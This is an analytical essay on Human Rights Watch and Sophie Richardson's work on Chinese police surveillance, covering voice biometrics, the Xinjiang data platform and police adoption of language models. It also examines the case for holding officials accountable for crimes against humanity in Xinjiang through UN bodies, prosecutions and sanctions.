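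The software seems only to have matched a hotel guest against a list, although the newspaper presented this as predictive policing. The visit might be defensible if checking on drug users prevents crime. The monitoring is much harder to defend, because it followed from Mai's sister's record and not from anything police found him doing. The alert also depended on police receiving hotel registrations in general, including those of guests with no connection to any crime.

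### The voice database

The ministry began building its national voice database in 2012, with Anhui province as one of the pilots. By 2015 police in Anhui had collected 70,000 voice patterns. This collection was small compared with national police databases, which held more than a billion faces and DNA samples from 40 million people. According to Human Rights Watch, the designated supplier was iFlytek, an Anhui company that produced 80 percent of the country's speech recognition technology. The company did not answer a letter HRW sent in August 2017.

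To build the database, officers record a person's voice, often while taking fingerprints and photographs, and link the sample to the person's identification number. When they have a recording from a crime, an automatic speaker recognition program checks it against the stored voice patterns for a match. Anhui police were also testing the program on live phone calls, to alert them when it detected a voice they were looking for.

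The technology had serious limits at the time. Emotion and other circumstances of speech affected its accuracy. A speech recognition expert told HRW that a system could listen to at most 50 phone lines at once when tracing one voice. False matches were also a problem, since a program that wrongly matched only one call in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alerts for every million innocent calls. Chinese courts had a conviction rate above 99 percent, so a person wrongly identified by the program could have great difficulty getting a court to correct the mistake.

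HRW thought police should collect biometrics only to investigate serious crimes, and only from people they had found to be involved in wrongdoing. Anhui police went well beyond that. They took voice samples from three women suspected of sex work, two of whom were suspected only of administrative offences. A police station in Xuancheng took samples from migrant workers to learn about "the actual situation regarding the migrant population." In Zhengzhou, in Henan province, police took samples from Uyghur migrants. By contrast, the more than 3,500 voice samples held by Spanish police came from people convicted of crimes.

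### The scam call

In February 2017 the Chinese news site *The Paper* reported that the Anhui system had helped stop a phone scam. A scammer had called a woman in the city of Huainan and was telling her step by step how to transfer her money. The system recognised the scammer's voice and alerted the police, who cut off the call.

Stopping fraud is a legitimate aim, and according to this account the system achieved it. Its legality is more doubtful. Chinese law let investigators tap the phones of suspects in serious crimes, and of people connected to them, with only a supervisor's approval. It is far from clear that this covers monitoring the phone line of someone who might receive a call from a criminal. As for necessity, police could perhaps have blocked the scammer's number or asked banks to delay suspicious transfers. But scammers can change their numbers more easily than their voices,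 so voice recognition might catch some whom these milder methods would miss.

Proportionality depends on how many other people's calls the system was analysing. If police were monitoring a known scammer's line, the investigation was targeted and, with independent approval, could well pass the test. If they were scanning calls across Anhui for any voice on a list, they intruded on many people to catch a few. The 50-line limit suggests the system was closer to targeted monitoring, at least in 2017, but iFlytek advertised a "mass automated voice recognition and monitoring system," which suggests it was aiming for widespread scanning.

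It also matters whose voices are on the list. Government reports said police would use the technology for "stability maintenance," a term that can cover the suppression of peaceful dissent. Police could use the same system to cut off both scammers and dissidents. Limiting it to fraud would keep much of the benefit, but somebody independent of the police would have to enforce the limit. Richardson worried that the authorities could "easily misuse that data," given their history of unchecked surveillance and retaliation against critics. Her proposed moratorium would have stopped the good uses along with the bad, and some people would probably have lost money to fraud as a result.

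### The Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang took data collection much further. In February 2018 Human Rights Watch exposed the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that gathered information from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and officials' home visits. The system sent officials lists of people to investigate, which they were supposed to act on the same day. Some people on the lists ended up in the region's detention camps. Wang, not Richardson, was the spokesperson for this release.

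A police researcher described how a data platform in one Xinjiang county would treat a farmer who usually bought 5 kilos of fertiliser and suddenly bought 15. Officers would visit to check how the farmer was using it, then lower the alert level if they found no problem.

HRW also obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used to communicate with the Xinjiang platform. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered the app in late 2018. HRW's resulting report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), showed that officials had instructions to investigate many kinds of lawful behaviour. Grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, "not socializing with neighbors," and having any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. HRW did not log in to the app or connect to the platform's servers, so the central system remained "largely a black box."

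HRW wanted China to shut down the platform and delete all the data. In 2017, Richardson had asked China only to pause until better laws existed.

Wang researched and wrote the report, and Richardson edited it. Seamus Tuohy, HRW's information security director, guided the technical work, and Greg Walton, an independent expert, volunteered advice throughout. Richardson and Arvind Ganesan, who directed HRW's work on business and human rights, also signed a letter asking two of the companies behind the system how it identified "problematic" people and whether the companies had checked for harm to human rights. Neither company had replied when HRW published the report.

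### How well the systems worked

Chinese police say their systems solve and prevent crime. Government media credited speaker recognition with helping to solve cases of fraud, drug trafficking, kidnapping and blackmail. Xinjiang police publicised two cases in which the platform had helped, one of petty theft and one of an unlawful financial transaction. The region had also suffered violence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi.

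Some of these successes may well be genuine, but a list of solved cases doesn't show how many the police would have solved anyway, or how many innocent people they investigated. Two minor cases are also a small benefit compared with the intrusion of a system that seems to have collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. These examples fall far short of the detailed public account of benefits that Emmerson thought governments owed.

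HRW's own evidence suggests that the systems often worked poorly. Chinese academics reported that other agencies resisted giving the police data, that frontline officers collected it carelessly, and that few officers could analyse it. In a December 2018 commentary, HRW called China's surveillance capabilities "more fearsome in theory than in practice." Officials in Xinjiang described entering data from early morning until midnight. One woman under house arrest said her minders photographed her doing various things around the house, went home, and later sent in the pictures as if they had taken them on different days.

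In the Police Cloud release, Richardson described authorities as "increasingly able to track everyone's every move," while two experts who had reviewed it doubted that police had enough data to follow large numbers of people in real time. She was describing a trend, but a reader could easily have thought police could already do this.

Poor performance weakens the police's legal case, because a measure with little chance of achieving its aim fails the necessity test. HRW made a similar point about predictive policing in the United States. The software learns from past police reports, so it tends to predict where police will go, which may not be where most crime happens.

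Yang (2019), writing in the *Financial Times*, found no evidence that the Xinjiang platform used AI to make decisions about individuals, although tools such as facial recognition helped supply it with data. To train a model to identify future terrorists, people would first have to decide who counted as one. They would also have to want to avoid false alarms, which did not appear to concern a government holding some 1.8 million people in camps. HRW had already reported that much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else.

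On the evidence available in 2019, Yang was probably right. This weakens any claim that advanced AI made the mass detentions possible. It barely weakens Richardson's position, which was about the data police collected and the lack of limits on their power, because even a simple rule can do a lot of harm when police are allowed to detain anyone it flags.

### American suppliers and newer AI

In September 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation that added details HRW had been unable to see, based on leaked emails and databases, confidential documents and more than 100 interviews. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reported that the Xinjiang platform used software from Landasoft, a Chinese company that had previously sold IBM's i2 police analysis program. A Landasoft manager wrote that its product was "developed based on i2."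 HRW had identified a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor as the platform's supplier. Both accounts can be right if several companies provided parts of the platform.

The leaked material also supports the view that the technology was fairly crude. Xinjiang administrators sorted people by risk, often with 100-point scores that fell for reasons such as growing a beard or being Uyghur. Engineers rushed to fix a bug so that hundreds of people classed as high-risk could be released. Yet a former government engineer said officers were told that "computers cannot lie." In one week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and most of them were detained.

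Kang also found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance firms over 25 years. IBM said it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and had no record of i2 sales to Xinjiang's police. IBM and the other companies that responded said they had complied with the law. That may be true, because American restrictions on police equipment for China date from 1989 and don't cover many general-purpose products. HRW had asked governments for export controls in 2019, and Taipei Times (2025) reported that US lawmakers from both parties were calling for stronger controls. The Xinjiang government said that it used surveillance against terrorism and crime, respected privacy and did not target any ethnic group.

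In one of Kang's cases, a farming family in Jiangsu has tried about 20 times in recent years to go to Beijing to petition over the seizure of its land. The authorities receive information about the family's train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases and phone calls, and men often seize family members before they can leave.

Chinese police have since begun to adopt language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, described the use of AI in policing, courts and prisons, and identified iFlytek as a major provider of systems based on language models. Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they were using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for tasks such as risk prediction and data analysis. One bureau in Gansu province said its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle characteristics.

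Ryan and colleagues warned that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, and thought the use of generative AI in city surveillance was still at a fairly early stage. Wang was one of their outside reviewers, so their report is not fully independent of HRW's work. The direction is still worrying, because in 2017 Chinese police were struggling with inconsistent records and a shortage of officers to analyse them, and language models are well suited to helping with both. In May 2026 the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) noted new reporting on private Chinese companies' tools for profiling individuals in detail and even predicting their behaviour.

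Richardson's 2017 statements concerned older systems, but her conditions depend on the law and on who supervises the police, so they would apply equally to these newer ones. China has met the conditions only partly, at best. It has adopted a Personal Information Protection Law since 2017, but the Party still directly controls the police, prosecutors and courts. According to Ryan and colleagues, Chinese courts acquitted just 418 people in 2024.

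## Accountability for crimes against humanity

In April 2021, Human Rights Watch (HRW) concluded in *Break Their Lineage, Break Their Roots* that the Chinese government had committed, and was still committing, crimes against humanity against Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. Richardson edited the report, Maya Wang researched and wrote parts of it, and a Stanford Law School clinic under Beth Van Schaack helped prepare it. HRW did not accuse China of genocide, although the US State Department and the parliaments of Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands had already done so.

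### Why intent matters

HRW took its definition of crimes against humanity from the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC). A prosecutor has to prove an act on the treaty's list, such as torture, enslavement or unlawful imprisonment, and four things about the circumstances:

- There was a widespread or systematic attack.
- It was directed against civilians.
- The perpetrator knew about it.
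- A state or organisation had a policy of carrying it out.

The list of acts that can constitute genocide is shorter: killing members of a group, seriously harming them, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. The perpetrator must also intend to destroy the group, at least in part. According to the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*, this means physical destruction, and intending to wipe out a group's culture or disperse its members is not enough.

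Much of what HRW documented in Xinjiang fits forced assimilation at least as well as physical destruction. The authorities had damaged or destroyed two-thirds of the region's mosques, sent officials to stay overnight in people's homes, and put some detainees' children in state boarding schools. HRW treated the attack on Uyghurs' religion and culture as persecution, which is a crime against humanity even without intent to destroy them as a people.

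The evidence on births is harder to classify. Sterilisations surged in Xinjiang in 2017 and 2018 while plummeting in the rest of China, and one prefecture ordered that all women who met the conditions be fitted with contraceptive devices immediately. Preventing births can be an act of genocide, so the dispute is about what officials intended. They had described minority population growth as excessive and a security threat, which suggests they wanted fewer Uyghurs. But they were also enforcing birth limits that China had for decades imposed, often brutally, on most Han couples.

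HRW had much better evidence of a policy of mass detention. In 2017 Wang Yongzhi, a Communist Party official in Yarkand, ordered the release of more than 7,000 camp inmates. The Party detained and prosecuted him, then publicised his confession. It also opened 12,000 investigations that year into other Xinjiang cadres for similar infractions, 20 times as many as the year before. This is strong evidence that the leadership wanted the detentions carried out, but much weaker evidence of whether it wanted to destroy the Uyghurs.

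Human Rights Watch (HRW) wrote that it had not documented genocidal intent "at this time," and Richardson told reporters that nothing in the report ruled out such a finding, according to Transcend Media Service's *China’s Treatment of Uighurs Is ‘Crimes against Humanity’*. That seems a fair reading of the evidence HRW had. The Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel of international experts, went further in December 2021 and found both crimes against humanity and genocide, as The Diplomat's *In 2022 the World Must Hold China to Account for Genocide* (2021) recounts. China denies genocide and says that the camps provided vocational training and helped fight extremism.

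Richardson has since used both terms. In July 2025 she spoke of "alleged crimes against humanity and genocide," and in May 2026, in remarks published as *No Deals without Freedom* (Richardson, 2026), she used both without "alleged." She didn't explain the change or cite new evidence of intent. In August 2026 a CHRD statement on Xinjiang, which quotes her, mentioned only crimes against humanity. Her proposals don't depend on a finding of genocide, since HRW made nearly all of them in 2021 without one.

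### Her argument

Richardson's case for accountability has three main premises:

1. Chinese officials keep committing abuses partly because they pay no real price for them.
2. Other governments spare China measures that they use against weaker violators.
3. A real prospect of prosecution could change how officials behave.

She set out the first two in March 2021 before the US Commission on International Religious Freedom. In *A Religious Minority Enslaved* (Richardson, 2021), she said Beijing had "never really been forced to pay any particular cost" for horrific violations. She wanted governments to treat Beijing as they had treated others responsible for serious crimes, citing the responses to North Korea, Venezuela and the persecution of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar.

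Her claim about consequences was too strong, because she also mentioned that the Trump administration had already sanctioned some officials and companies. She put it better in July 2025, when she testified on behalf of CHRD to a Senate subcommittee. In *The Status of Democracy and Human Rights in Hong Kong* (Richardson, 2025), she called American measures "minor irritants" that Beijing had largely built into its business model.

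Stronger penalties might not work, even if the existing ones have been too weak. Chinese leaders may believe that mass detention protects their rule, and may be willing to accept severe penalties to continue it. Local officials who resist the policy risk prison at home, as Wang Yongzhi's case shows, and that risk is much more immediate than the remote chance of a trial abroad for carrying it out. Foreign prosecution therefore seems more likely to influence the senior officials who set the policy, but they are also the hardest to bring before a court.

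Richardson made a modest claim about deterrence, telling the Senate that making justice a tangible prospect for officials "could make them reconsider" widespread abuses. Nobody has tested this on Chinese officials. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: China* reported that there had been no accountability for crimes against humanity in Xinjiang.

Richardson's case for accountability rests only partly on deterrence. In December 2022 she told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that even if Beijing radically changed its policies the next day, those responsible would still need to face investigation and prosecution. Someone who accepts that victims are owed justice can support trials without expecting them to change Chinese policy.

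### The United Nations

Such trials are unlikely to take place at the ICC because China has not joined the court and, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, can veto a referral. HRW therefore proposed a UN commission of inquiry, a panel of experts that would establish the facts, identify those responsible and recommend how to hold them to account. It could not convict anyone, but national prosecutors could use its work. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, could create the commission by resolution.

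On 31 August 2022, the last day of Michelle Bachelet's term as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, her office published its own assessment of Xinjiang. It concluded that arbitrary and discriminatory detention there "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity," and did not mention genocide.

At a December 2022 hearing, transcribed in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *The CECC at 20* (2023), Richardson explained the UN office's use of the word "may." She understood that the office thought only a court could decide whether the abuses were crimes against humanity, and that it was not playing down their scale. She also pointed out that the office had drawn heavily on Chinese government documents, which Beijing had not disowned. Beijing rejected the assessment as a whole as "completely illegal and void." Most of its 122-page response concerned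 the need to fight terrorism, according to the blog China Law & Policy.

On 6 October 2022 the Council voted against debating the assessment, by 19 votes to 17 with 11 abstentions. Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022) noted that this was only the second time in 16 years that the Council had defeated a motion.

The Human Rights Council's vote against debating Xinjiang is good evidence that China gets special treatment. In 2017 the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim countries, joined the European Union in presenting a Council resolution on Myanmar's crimes against the Rohingya. Only China and one other state voted against it. Yet Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar, all members of the organisation, were among the states that voted against the Xinjiang debate, according to FIDH's *UN Human Rights Council voted against debate on human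 rights violations* (2022). A month after that vote, the Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran with only six votes against.

Richardson urged Congress to see the October vote as "a victory in the longer effort" to hold officials accountable. Several states that rarely criticised Beijing had voted for the debate because they thought no country should be above scrutiny. She wrote that the motion had failed by only two votes, though two more votes in favour would only have tied it. Rana Siu Inboden of the University of Texas, another witness, also thought the vote had been winnable. She said the United States and its allies had introduced the motion late and could have won over some abstainers by lobbying harder.

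Later events have not supported that optimism. According to the CHRD statement of August 2026, the Council had still neither held a dedicated discussion of China's record nor set up a body to monitor it. CHRD's requests for the September session were fairly modest. It wanted the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, to explain publicly what had become of the 2022 recommendations and to outline options for collecting evidence and investigating. It also wanted governments to question Türk and ask China to admit UN experts.

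Richardson has also called for a special rapporteur on China, an independent expert who would monitor the country and report to the Council. Some governments saw the 2022 vote as a fight between Washington and Beijing and didn't want to take sides. A rapporteur would work for neither government and could be a contact for Chinese activists whom Beijing keeps out of the UN. Teng Biao, a Chinese human rights scholar at the same hearing, warned that the Chinese authorities intimidate and sometimes detain people whom visiting UN experts want to interview. A rapporteur would probably have to work mainly from outside China, as Bachelet's staff did.

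### Prosecutions, sanctions and company checks

National courts can pursue accountability without the UN. Under universal jurisdiction, a country can prosecute certain grave crimes, such as torture, even if they took place elsewhere. Commanders and civilian superiors can be guilty too, if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. HRW also encouraged prosecutors to open structural investigations, which collect evidence about a whole situation to prepare for later cases.

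Richardson called universal jurisdiction cases "notoriously difficult" but possible. The Uyghur Human Rights Project and the World Uyghur Congress submitted one in Argentina in August 2022, according to Just Security's *A UN Report Implicates the Chinese Government in Crimes Against Humanity* (2022). Such cases are difficult partly because investigators can't work freely in Xinjiang and suspects can stay in China. A prosecutor would also have to prove a particular person's guilt to a criminal standard, which HRW's evidence of a policy wouldn't do.

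Sanctions on individuals are much easier to impose because they don't require a trial. HRW recommended visa and travel bans and other targeted penalties, and thought they would work better if several governments acted together. Sanctions can also target people outside China who help Beijing. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Geneva* reports that in March 2025 the United States restricted visas for current and former Thai officials involved in deporting Uyghurs. Such officials may well value access to the United States more than a police chief in Xinjiang does.

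Because sanctions had achieved so little, Richardson proposed in 2025 that democracies also make symbolic meetings with senior Chinese and Hong Kong leaders conditional on the release of detained activists. The proposal, like her position on the Olympics, is based on the idea that Beijing values the appearance of foreign approval. However, a government that refuses meetings loses chances to raise cases in person.

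One of the prisoners she named was Chow Hang-tung, a lawyer who had helped organise Hong Kong's annual vigils for the victims of Tiananmen. In September 2026 a Hong Kong court sentenced Chow to seven years and three months for "inciting subversion," according to Front Line Defenders' *Chow Hang-tung sentenced to seven years and three months in prison*.

Her remaining proposal was for Congress to require American companies to carry out human rights due diligence, as she had earlier urged Olympic sponsors to do. She complained that executives from BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had joined senior Hong Kong officials at a summit in November 2023, and that there was little sign they had used such opportunities to ask for prisoners' release. But requiring companies to check for harm in their own business would not necessarily have led the executives to make that request.

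HRW thought that government interference made proper factory inspections impossible in Xinjiang. An import ban avoids this problem, because companies don't need to inspect a factory if they stop buying from it. Richardson praised Congress for passing the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which restricts imports from the region, and wanted regular public reviews of whether customs officers had enough resources to enforce it. Inboden worried that goods barred from the United States would go to other markets, so the law's effect depends partly on other countries passing similar ones.

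### Interference and other interests

Beijing usually replies that Xinjiang is an internal matter. In a submission to an advisory committee of the Human Rights Council, it complained that others use human rights to "interfere" in countries' internal affairs. It had already won a Council resolution in 2018 that emphasised dialogue and "mutually beneficial cooperation." Richardson objected that the resolution specified no action against governments that refuse to cooperate.

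She answered that the international system exists because governments often fail to protect their own people, who then need somewhere else to appeal. This is convincing where China has accepted the obligation. It ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988, so it can hardly dismiss questions about torture as an internal matter. Trying its officials in a foreign court without its consent is a larger intrusion. HRW justifies such trials by citing customary international law, which generally allows states to prosecute crimes against humanity.

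Many governments accept all this and still do little, because they fear for their other interests in China. Richardson told the Senate that successive US administrations had settled for "strong rhetoric, symbolic gestures, and weak penalties" for this reason. According to *The Global Dimensions of the Chinese Government Human Rights Abuses*, Stanford CDDRL's summary of a talk she gave at the university in March 2024, democracies failed because they were in denial about where Xi was heading, put other interests first, coordinated poorly over the long term, and dismissed individual threats as oddities that needed no broader response.

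She also argued that ignoring the abuses does harm, because Beijing's repression extends into democracies. Such transnational repression is a government's effort to silence critics who live abroad, including by punishing their relatives at home. In 2021 she cited Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur activist in the United States whose sister was serving a 20-year sentence in China. At Stanford she described surveillance, harassment and threats of violence against Chinese students overseas, and attempts to get politicians friendly to Beijing elected. CHRD said that in August 2026 the Chinese embassy in Argentina pressured the Buenos Aires city legislature into cancelling an event with Uyghur speakers.

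A government could prosecute Beijing's agents on its own soil, which Inboden called an incredibly important step, without trying to hold anyone to account for abuses in Xinjiang. That would help with surveillance and threats but do nothing for a relative in a Chinese prison. That limit is the best support for Richardson's view that governments must also address the root causes. Still, she has not shown that the benefits of doing so outweigh the harm to trade and diplomatic relations that governments fear, which could be large.

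### Documenting cases at CHRD

CHRD gathers the kind of evidence that investigators would need. It counted 1,545 prisoners of conscience convicted between 2019 and 2024 for peacefully exercising or advocating human rights. Of these, 123 were in Hong Kong, where the average sentence under the 2020 National Security Law was 5.15 years. In the available data, Hong Kong had more convictions for subversion and inciting subversion than all of mainland China.

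In May 2026 Richardson gave a figure of 1,451 political prisoners still in detention, out of more than 4,000 whom CHRD had documented since 2019. The earlier figure counts convictions over a period, while this one counts people in custody at one time, so comparing them does not show whether repression has grown or shrunk.

Both figures cover only known cases and fall far short of the total. HRW estimated in its 2026 world report that several hundred thousand Uyghurs remained unjustly imprisoned. A *Financial Times* investigation that CHRD cited put the capacity of Xinjiang's detention facilities at about 627,000.

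In September 2026, Chinese Human Rights Defenders published a report on torture. Its researchers took 562 torture cases from the group's own database and set aside 353 from 2015 or earlier, the year of the last review by the UN Committee against Torture. That left 209 prisoners of conscience who had made allegations about 2016 to 2025. The researchers also spoke to 25 activists, relatives and lawyers. They found that:

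- 35 percent of the cases involved a lack of adequate medical care, and 16 prisoners died in detention, apparently as a result.
- One in five prisoners said someone had beaten them.
- 15 percent said that they had been tortured to force a confession.
- There was official indication of an investigation in 1 percent of the cases, or about two people, and no information suggesting that anyone had been prosecuted or disciplined.

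These percentages can't show how common torture is in Chinese prisons, because everyone in the sample had alleged it. The sample may also miss the worst cases, since prisoners whom nobody can contact are unlikely to be recorded in a database. The finding about investigations is more useful. The authorities might have looked into some allegations without telling anyone, but Beijing's report to the UN committee, submitted five years late, gave no information on accountability for torturing prisoners of conscience.

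Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD) also takes such evidence to UN experts. Its *CHRD submission to WGEID on short-term enforced disappearances* documented 214 prisoners of conscience whom police had held between 2015 and 2025 under "residential surveillance at a designated location," a form of secret detention. It found that 75 of them had faced public order charges that did not meet the legal requirements for this kind of detention.

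This dependence on outside documentation helps explain why Richardson opposed American funding cuts. In July 2025 she urged the Senate to restore support for Radio Free Asia and Voice of America, and to reject a White House budget office recommendation to eliminate China-focused funding for democracy and human rights work. She said the cuts would help Xi and put activists at risk. Human rights groups have an interest in such funding, but if fewer people record cases now, prosecutors will have less evidence later, even if governments become more willing to act.

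### The second book and noninterference

At Stanford, Richardson was finishing a book called *Great Changes Unseen in a Century*, about protecting democracy and human rights from Xi. It does not seem to have been published. In July 2026 her author page at Just Security, an online forum on law and security, still listed only her book on Cambodia.

She also doesn't seem to have publicly revisited that book's account of noninterference. She came closest in written testimony in December 2022, when she said that over two decades China had changed from "a relatively benign actor" in the international human rights system into a significant global threat to human rights. She was writing about the UN and didn't mention the Five Principles.

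Some of the behaviour she described there fits her earlier account quite well. A government that sincerely believed in noninterference might vote against inquiries into Myanmar and Iran as well as itself. Pressuring a city legislature in Argentina or trying to influence foreign elections is much harder to reconcile with the principle. Her earlier work could explain this if she now thinks Xi has abandoned noninterference, or that China only ever applied it to relations between governments and not to its critics abroad, but she has not said which.
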